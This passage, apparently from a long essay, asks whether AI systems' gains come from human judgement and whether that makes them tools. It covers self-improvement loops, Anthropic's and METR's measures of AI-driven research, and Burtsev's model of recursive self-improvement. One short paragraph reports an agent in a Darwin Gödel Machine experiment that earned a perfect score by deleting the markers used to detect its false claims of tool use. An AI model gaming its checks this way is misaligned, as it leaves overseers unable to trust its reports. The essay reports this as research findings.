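In all four systems, people set the goal but didn't approve individual changes. Contractors had to read GPT-3's answers to rank them, while Absolute Zero's designers only had to specify what counted as a valid puzzle. As this kind of training develops, people judge fewer outputs and instead supply rules and tests.

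### Is a fixed test a human judgement?

A critic can reply that a test is just human judgement written down in advance. Somebody decided which answers are right, and the computer applies that decision thousands of times. This is a fair description of an answer key. DeepSeek's program marks an answer wrong by comparing it with an existing one, much as Block's lookup machine finds a reply that someone prepared.

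That description fits the rules of Go less well. The rules determine who has won any finished game, including millions of games that nobody has seen, but their inventors had no opinion about those games. Similarly, Python's designers decided what each instruction does, but they didn't work out the output of every program. The distinction between storing and computing answers therefore applies to judgements too. An answer key stores judgements about particular questions, while rules let a machine compute new ones. The tests in SWE-bench are somewhere in between, because a programmer wrote them for a particular problem but they can accept a solution the programmer never considered.

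Even a stored judgement is different from the gain itself. A stopwatch measures whether a runner is getting faster, and people set the race at 100 metres, but the runner does the running. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero needed good moves to win its 100 games, and the rules of Go had existed for centuries without supplying those moves.

Some standards come from nature rather than from people. A child who leans too far while learning to walk falls over, and nobody had to decide that this was a failure. A bridge stands or collapses whatever its engineer thinks of the design. Neither the child nor the engineer created these standards, so having to learn from a standard made elsewhere can't be a reason to deny that a learner is intelligent.

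Present AI systems are rarely evaluated against the physical world. Tan and colleagues arrange methods of checking in five levels: tests and exact answers, simulations, attempts to reproduce a published result, experiments with instruments, and experts' opinions where no definite answer exists. Of the 55 improvement loops they counted, 53 relied on one of the first three methods. Only one, in robotics, relied on physical experiments, which are slower and more expensive than running a program.

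The critic is right that people made most of the evaluators, but this seems to matter little for intelligence. If a woman stranded on an island becomes excellent at chess by playing against herself, nobody would credit her gains to the people who made the rules. Tests against nature also depend on many human decisions. A laboratory instrument may measure how strongly a drug binds to a protein, but somebody has to decide that this is worth measuring.

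Unlike nature, the makers of a fixed test can choose it to produce a particular result. If DeepSeek had picked questions identical to those on the AIME, a higher score would show little beyond the choice of questions. Turing had the same worry about a trainer who fixes the outcome in advance. The worry weakens as a test covers more cases that its makers have not worked out.

### What happens without outside checks

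AI systems tend to do badly when they judge their own improvements, as a critic of human-made tests might ask them to. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to problems from Cobbe's collection. Its score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds because it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising, its score rose to 97.5%.

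GPT-4 is an old model, and the newer DeepSeek-R1-Zero did learn to check its own work usefully, but it learned by practising against an answer key. Chen and colleagues say that most new systems for revising answers now use an outside signal, such as a search engine or the result of running a program. They call this a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable. They also describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, as the models increasingly just reworded their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round led them to produce new information again.

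The same problem can affect training. Suppose a model answers Cobbe's soda problem 16 times, giving the wrong answer (11) twelve times and the right answer (14) four times. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority, DeepSeek's formula gives each wrong answer a value of about +0.58 and each right one about −1.73, so training makes the mistake more common. A correct answer key would reverse the signs. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop, because training reinforces the errors the model is most confident about.

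Self-made training data can also lead to model collapse, in which a model loses the less common parts of what it learned. Imagine a model that writes a rare word once in every 1,000 words on average, and a successor that learns word frequencies only from a 1,000-word sample of its output. The chance that the rare word is missing from the sample is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.37$$

If a word is missing from the text a model generates, a successor trained only on that text gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model trained this way can recover it. Real models lose words more gradually, but the principle is similar. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models on their predecessors' text. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits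 with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human data in the training data, the models deteriorated much less.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares an enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. The comparison fits training on unfiltered output but not Absolute Zero, where the model made its own data and the interpreter checked it. Self-made data seems safe enough if something outside the model determines which of it is correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be completely closed. Nobody knows how little outside information is enough.

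An outside check doesn't guarantee improvement either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on code with a genuine pass-or-fail reward, and its scores rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Training like Absolute Zero's can fail when the setter keeps producing a narrow range of puzzles that earn rewards, which leaves the solver little to learn. A system may also improve steadily at a task that is no longer worth doing, and its scores won't show this because they measure only how well it does the task.

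Systems can also tamper with the tests used to evaluate them. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had used tools when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

A more encouraging case is A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues consider the closest published system to a fully closed loop. Over several weeks, it proposed changes to the further training of a model with 30 billion weights, ran the experiments and selected which changes to keep, with no human involved. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal measure of progress reached record highs while its score on the outside test did not change. The system detected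 this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. It could correct its own evaluator, but it needed the outside test to detect the error.

So if P1 allows a system to use a test that people made, AlphaGo Zero's gains can count as its own. If P1 instead requires a system to rely only on its own judgement, it favours the arrangement in which systems learn worst. Mathematicians show each other their proofs because people don't learn well that way either.

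### Where the system ends

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. *From AGI to ASI* answers that the word is structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. That definition is enough to describe a process, but P1 requires a system's gains to come from the system itself, so P1 needs a boundary between the system and everything else.

The narrowest definition of the system is a single set of weights. AlphaGo Zero improves itself by this definition, since one network plays, learns and plays again. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its language model's weights, so it improves itself only if the system also includes the harness, the code around the model. Including the harness seems reasonable because the agents wrote the better version, but anyone who does so should also count the tools that engineers add to other agents as part of those agents.

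A wider boundary includes a line of models. If Claude writes code for training the next Claude, no single model has improved itself, but the line may have. Good's machines would count as improving themselves only in this sense. Similarly, a family's knowledge may grow over generations as parents teach their children, but each child's gains still come partly from someone else. Under a strict reading of P1, then, no model in the line would be intelligent, except perhaps one that also learned by itself, even if no human had been involved for a century.

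The widest definition of the system includes the laboratory and its people. Sienicki and Sienicki describe recursive improvement as something that AI agents, humans, evaluators and computers can do together. In this sense, a company that uses its models to build better models improves itself, but so does any firm that trains its staff, and the company was already doing so before it had any useful models. If the system includes its human developers, as it does when Chollet counts the developer as part of it, P2 can be true while the system's gains still come from itself. The question about the model therefore remains open.

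Whether a system counts as improving itself can depend on where its boundary is drawn. One example is a customer-service model at Keeta, the international food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's training recursive self-improvement. The model answers customers, and an outside commercial model looks for its mistakes and writes corrections. Keeta's model then learns from the corrections by on-policy self-distillation, as in the example of the accounting firm. Each new version must pass a simulation test and a trial with customers, and a person approves its release. After five rounds, 1.97% of the model's conversations were faulty, down from 6.42%. The figure for GPT-5.4, the commercial model it was meant to replace, was 4.60%.

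Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is "self-improving in the source of its experience and of its teacher" but still needs help to run. How far it improves itself depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the weights, the model makes the mistakes and does the learning, but the corrections come from outside. If it includes all the software, most of the work is internal, and a person only approves the result. If it includes the whole company, Keeta has improved its own service, although it bought some of the help.

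### When is it true that gains come from human judgement?

The fairest way to test P2 is to treat the model and its harness as the system, since that is what people usually mean by an AI system. The answer then depends on what "come from" means.

If P2 means that people judged the outputs the system learned from, it is true of GPT-3's training on contractors' rankings and false of AlphaGo Zero's and Absolute Zero's practice sessions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a less clear case because it learned partly from answers that people had already worked out. Current commercial models learn in several of these ways, so P2 is true of only some of their gains.

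If it means only that the gains depended on human judgement at some point, P2 is true of every AI system so far. People chose the goal, designed the learning algorithm and supplied at least the rules. But P1 would then have to require gains that don't depend on anyone else's judgement, and no schoolchild or chess player improves that way.

P2 might also mean that human judgement fully explains the gains. This reading would support C1, because the system would have contributed nothing, but it is false of all four systems. DeepMind's researchers could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, and they gave AlphaGo Zero the same rules he played by.

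## What the human share of the work says about AI progress

AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero practised on games and puzzles, but people did the research that produced them. AI companies now use their models for research too, and some publish estimates of how much of it the models do. Based on these estimates, some people expect AI to improve itself without people before long. Others reply that people still set the direction of the research, and that this is the part that matters. If they are right, P2 (the claim that present AI systems' gains come from human judgement) could stay true in an important sense even if the human share of the work became tiny.

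### How much of the work AI does

Code is the easiest part of the work to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that staff merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

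In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and according to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The count also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

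Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research and development as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led over 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. Any such percentage depends on how the company divides up the work, because deciding what the next model should be good at may take an afternoon while repairing a data pipeline may take a month.

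Anthropic also compares Claude with people on a fixed task. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. But the person and the models all started with the same program.

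Staff estimates are less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because of its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at judging such gains.

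METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speed of AI progress itself, which none of these figures does. A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public evidence, mainly an index of benchmark scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gives 1.4.

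METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia, METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

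Code output per engineer rose more than 45 times while progress roughly doubled. Something other than writing code must be limiting progress, and deciding what to work on is an obvious candidate.

### Can AI choose the direction?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If these scores were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result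 didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents need experts to suggest a direction for their research. It covered ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each one, five Claude agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea.

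The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures for which people had contributed ideas, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owes something to luck.

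Their other comparison is more relevant to direction-setting. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. The agents evidently didn't need an expert to suggest a method, but they relied heavily on published literature, which people wrote. When the failure to fix was agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of the same approach. People had also decided which failures to work on and how to score them.

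In a small case from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on tests of the ten failures to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full process, scored 72%.

Researchers make smaller choices of direction all day. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%.

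Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were like the first set and the rest like the second, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24% of the time. That would be a poor record for the person in charge, but useful from an assistant who speaks up when things are going badly. The improvement over five months is better evidence than either percentage, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

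*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates a researcher's judgement from programming skill. In its test, a model or a human expert decides which experiments to run on an AI research problem, and the same programming agent always carries them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. When the researchers hid the scoring method from an earlier model, so that it had to judge its own progress, its efficiency fell by about half. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The strongest human contestants measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

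TasteVal gives everyone the problem, whereas *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice between problems. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig et al. kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were not clearly better than chance. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it, as Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

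There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures only agreement with experts, who may have been wrong. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs that addressed different questions, but got only about four of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question right. Baig and colleagues suspect that on those pairs, models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers the question. Still, if choosing research were the same skill as carrying it out, models that have proved famous conjectures ought to do better.

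### Is the remaining human part the one that matters?

Models are good at research when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method, but much less reliable at choosing goals. Anthropic acknowledges a natural objection to its figures, that the work humans still do matters most.

The objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend five choosing what to do and judging the results. If AI does the other 95 days' work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.9 days and the project takes 6.9. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes five days, so it can never go more than 20 times faster. In general, if a share $h$ of the original time stays at human speed and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

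$$S=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that stays at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

The human share also depends on when one measures it. People's five days of work are 5% of the original project but 72% of the 6.9 days the project takes with AI, and a company could truthfully report either number.

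A reader of an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than writing code, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, output can at most double. Since it rose eightfold, either the other work took less than an eighth of their time or they now give each line much less thought. The second seems likely. Another reader of the essay can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

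People disagree about how large the slow part is. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers work 40 times faster would much more than double progress. By the formula, about 49% of the process would have to stay at its old speed for a fortyfold gain to only double progress. That is possible, because the slow part can include more than human work, such as a training run that may take weeks whether a person or an AI starts it.

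The time people spend improving an AI system is a poor guide to how much their contribution matters. People can be the bottleneck without being the source of the gains, just as an official who takes a month to approve a building hasn't built any of it. Someone may also choose the right problem in a minute and save a laboratory a year of work.

A better guide is what would happen if AI made the same choices badly. Good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed, so it matters most when experiments are expensive. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner set to work could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour on one processor. Suppose an expert picks a useful method one time in five and an agent one time in twenty. The agent then needs four times as many attempts, which hardly matters if each one costs a few dollars but matters a great deal if each is a full-sized training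 run.

Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

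TasteVal offers some support for this. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions by how new they were. Most tuned or combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. But the human experts' solutions had no such component either, which suggests that on problems of this size, experts also make progress by combining what is known.

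However, no one would expect a test that allows 40 hours on one processor to produce the next Transformer. Such ideas are rare but can contribute a lot, since years of incremental work depended on the Transformer. Anthropic's reply is a good reason to expect fast progress in the next few years, even if people keep choosing the problems. It is less useful for judging whether that progress could continue for decades without new ideas, or whether people will have to supply them.

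The human share of the work can also shrink or move. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company added an automated reviewer. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. According to IT之家, automatic monitors now flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and pass only about 50 of the most urgent to a person.

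### When progress feeds on itself

A doubling of speed is different from progress that keeps accelerating because each improvement helps to produce the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical condition for the second. Suppose an AI system becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. This helps to build its successor, but further progress is now harder because the easier discoveries are already made. Whether the extra gain grows or fades from one system to the next depends on

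$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$, the recursive gain, is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- $\chi$, the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, integration, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- $\sigma$, the frontier hardness, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as ability rises.

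If $R$ is above 1, gains grow over successive systems. If it is below 1, they fade.

Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, on which one unit means that a fixed set of research tasks costs about 2.7 times less. Suppose $a$ is 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, so one unit of progress makes the remaining research about 2.7 times harder. If $\chi$ is 0.6, AI's help makes research about 2.5 times more productive ($e^{0.9}$). $R$ is then 0.9, and progress with the same staff and computers slows by about 10%. If $\chi$ rises to 0.8, research becomes about 3.3 times more productive, $R$ is 1.2, and progress speeds up by about 22%.

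The company in this example could have raised $\chi$ without removing anyone, perhaps by hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools so that good proposals no longer waited in a queue. Burtsev notes that $\chi$ can be high when people do a substantial part of the work, and low in a highly autonomous process whose results keep failing their tests. $\chi$ therefore differs from loop closure, which measures how far a process runs without human review. In this model, the system that improves itself may include the whole laboratory and its staff.

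In Burtsev's model, more money, computers or researchers speed up progress but do not by themselves change $R$. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly with $R$ below 1, and one whose $R$ has just passed 1 may look no different from its rivals. The time needed to build each successor also limits how fast gains compound. If $R$ is 1.2 and a new system takes half a year, an extra gain can grow by at most 20% every half-year, or 44% a year.

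$R$ also doesn't have to stay above 1. As researchers exhaust the discoveries an approach offers, $\sigma$ rises and eventually brings $R$ back down, until a new idea opens up more to discover. So the rare insights that Anthropic's reply sets aside might determine how long a period of self-amplification lasts.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose each of two companies returns 0.8 of a gain to its own later research and passes 0.3 to the other's. Together they have an $R$ of 1.1, even though neither would amplify its gains alone. Someone studying only one company could miss this amplification.

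Burtsev had no direct measurements of $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$, and chose values to illustrate different possibilities. The model can't show whether self-amplification has begun, but it identifies the quantities one would need to know to find out.

### Telling ability, speed and self-amplification apart

The amount of human work that went into a model is very weak evidence of what the model can do. If a thousand people and a group of agents separately arrived at the same weights, the two models would solve the same problems. But human help during the task does matter, because a result is weak evidence of the model's ability if a person corrected every second step. To measure ability, one should therefore record who contributed what while the system worked on a new problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn did by letting the model choose every experiment.

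The human share of the work can help to explain how fast AI progresses, but only together with how long each step takes and which steps have to wait for others. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI can't have done much of the work behind that acceleration, which was about as large as the one METR found in 2026.

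METR's finding is better evidence of feedback, because METR looked for other causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR's researchers are confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. But computing power was still growing, even if no faster than before, and this alone would sustain progress as further improvements became harder. AI's help could have doubled the pace while $R$ was still below 1. In that case, progress would slow if Anthropic stopped adding computers and people.

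Forecasts based on the human share also don't show whether AI progress will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and found that the company's AI research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Even then, gains will fade if research gets harder faster than the automated researchers improve.

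The most direct way to estimate the gain from better AI would be to give similar teams successive generations of a model, with the same computers and the same amount of time, and measure how much each team improves a standard starting system. To estimate $\chi$, a company could count how many of the improvements that AI proposes reach the next released model, and measure how much of their benefit remains. To estimate $\sigma$, it could have the same older model look for improvements to successively newer systems, and record how much more computing each further gain takes. METR or another outside group would need access to do this, and the company would have to keep its best model from some of its researchers for a while, which would set it back in a race with competitors.

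If such tests showed that $R$ was above 1, AI's contribution would be large enough to sustain an acceleration. People might still choose every problem and approve every release, in which case P2 would be true if it means only that the gains depend on human judgement, but false if it means that human judgement fully explains them.

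## Whether dependence on humans makes a system a tool

If people choose every problem an AI system works on and approve everything it produces, it seems natural to call the system their tool. In the argument at issue, the conclusion that present AI systems are tools (C2) rests instead on the claim that they are not intelligent (C1). This step needs the further premise that an artefact without intelligence of its own is a tool.

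That premise is doubtful. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines. The program was not intelligent, but once it had escaped Morris's control, nobody was using it for anything. People have also called intelligent beings tools. Aristotle described a slave as a living tool, although some slaves in Athens ran banks at the time. So we need to know what "tool" means before deciding whether C2 follows from C1.

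### Four meanings of "tool"

People call something a tool for at least four reasons:

- Someone made it for a purpose.
- Someone uses it.
- It has no goals of its own.
- It earns no credit for its results.

A hammer fits all four descriptions. A stone picked up to crack a nut fits all but the first, since nobody made it. Animals, people and computer programs are harder to classify.

Breeders selected a sheepdog's ancestors for herding, and a shepherd trains and uses the dog. But the dog also wants food and company, and may want to chase sheep when nobody has asked it to. If it brings back a stray ewe the shepherd hadn't noticed, it does so through its own ability. Turing's rule denies credit only for results that someone else has passed on, so the dog deserves some credit for bringing back the ewe.

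An apprentice carpenter learns almost everything from a master, who also decides what the apprentice works on. But nobody made the apprentice to do carpentry. The apprentice also has plans outside the workshop and deserves credit for working out how to fit an awkward joint.

A calculator is a tool in every sense. It can compute a product that nobody has worked out before, but its engineers supplied every step of the method.

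A chatbot has makers and users, and people disagree about whether it has goals. It deserves no credit for an answer it has memorised, but may deserve some for an answer it computes by a method it found during training.

Suppose a company asks a software agent to move its accounts to a new system and leaves it alone for three days. The agent decides which records to convert first, notices that two sets of totals don't match, and writes a program to find the cause. The company is using the agent but chose only the goal.

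| | Made for a purpose? | Used by someone? | Has its own goals? | Earns credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheepdog | Bred for one | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Apprentice | No | Yes, as a worker | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the answer |
| Software agent | Yes | Yes, with little supervision | Disputed | Depends on the step |

Dependence on human teaching does not make something a tool. If it did, the apprentice, who depends heavily on teaching, would be more of a tool than the calculator, which has never learned anything.

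Dependence on humans also doesn't determine whether someone made a system for a purpose. DeepMind made AlphaGo Zero to play Go, even though nobody judged its moves during training. Whether someone is using a system depends on what is happening now, not on how it was trained. Training matters more for who gets credit for an answer, because people may have supplied that answer in the training data, but this has to be checked for each answer. It is less clear whether a system can have goals of its own if people trained it to have them.

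### Libraries, markets and language models

The most developed case for the tool view compares language models with institutions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) draw on political science, psychology, statistics and sociology to argue that seeing these models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake.

They start with what people and other animals can do, which is to perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and form new goals. People pass on what they learn through cultural technologies such as writing and print, and coordinate through social technologies such as markets. The price of wheat, for example, reflects the harvests and needs of millions of people. A baker who watches the price can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. The price is useful even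 though it leaves out nearly all the detail, and we can explain its usefulness without supposing that the market has a mind.

Farrell and colleagues think large models do something similar with text. A model condenses an enormous body of writing and lets users rearrange it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

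Human work is prominent in this account, but Farrell and colleagues' reason for denying that the models are intelligent agents is that they lack the abilities of people and animals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could have these abilities one day, since "Human brains do, after all." They don't say that it would have to acquire them without human help, so they don't rely on P1, the premise that an intelligent system's gains must come from itself.

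Farrell and colleagues' list of abilities is a reasonable test, and some models do better on it now than in March 2025, when the article appeared. In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra acted in unfamiliar settings, worked out rules, and revised its account of a game when its predictions failed. The games are very simple worlds, but the model was doing more than summarising text. Farrell and colleagues have a stronger case on forming new goals, since models have been poor at judging which research is worth doing. Their comparison with earlier applicants fits a cover letter better than it fits the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which nobody had proved before.

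Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi defend the view again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call it a "category error" to expect large models to develop motives of their own, and they say present AI, like markets and bureaucracies, has nothing we could reasonably call intentions. People have long talked about nations and markets as if they had intentions, so a chatbot's seeming to want something is weak evidence that it does.

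But even if language models are a cultural technology, that doesn't rule out their being agents too. Shalizi, blogging as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval. A human interpreter also changes how ideas pass between minds, and is an agent.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They reject treating it like a separate species, and think people can and should keep it under control as a tool. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that AI affects society only when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to shape the results. Many of the limits on its power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving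 its own design. The guide gives air traffic control as an example of an institution that is slow to change, since it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the drawbacks of not replacing it.

None of this requires AI to be unintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to become far more advanced, and think their argument would still hold if it could improve itself. When they say that people *should* keep AI under control, they are recommending a policy, which would be unnecessary if AI could only ever be a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes so great that better governance and safety research are urgent. The two sides disagree about how powerful AI will become and how well institutions will contain it. Knowing how much time people spent on a model's training would not settle either question.

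### Credit for the people who label data

Sarkar's case for calling AI a tool is about who gets paid and recognised. Sarkar wants to credit data labellers alongside toolmakers and users. These labellers include radiologists, farmers and wildlife patrollers with expert knowledge. The founder of an Indian labelling company compared his staff to the labourers who built the Burj Khalifa, and said the engineer got all the credit. Sarkar replies that labelling takes creative judgement about the particular system, so labels are not an interchangeable supply like electricity. Sarkar also questions whether it is fair to give building workers so little credit.

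This is a good argument for paying labellers properly and acknowledging their work, but it would be just as good if the system they trained were intelligent. A brilliant surgeon's teachers also deserve pay and acknowledgement. If a company tripled its labellers' pay and published their names, the model's weights, and therefore its abilities, would stay the same.

Sarkar's historical example shows why credit and intelligence should be treated separately. Antoine, an enslaved gardener in nineteenth-century Louisiana, worked out how to graft pecan trees, which people had been unable to cultivate, and developed a pecan with a shell thin enough to crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation won an award for the nuts at an exhibition in 1876. Antoine's owners used him and his discovery made other people rich, but he was obviously intelligent and deserved the credit he never received. Sarkar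 uses such cases to draw a conclusion about what we owe workers, but doesn't extend it to what we might owe machines.

Sarkar separately argues that a model trained only on language does not understand it, because the model has no way to connect words with things. People make that connection by seeing, touching and hearing what words refer to as they learn them. Sarkar expects models to gain this understanding as they learn through bodies and several senses. This argument bears on intelligence, and its strength does not depend on whether labellers are poor.

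Sarkar may still be right that talk of "collaborating" with AI makes people forget the labellers. That would be a reason to avoid the word in advertisements and research papers, even for a system that did collaborate.

### From giving advice to acting

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the word "tool" in a different sense in 2012. The Singularity Institute, a charity, feared that a powerful AI would pursue some goal at humanity's expense. In a review titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that the charity had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a tool like Google Maps. The program compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

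Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, such as journey time. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action.

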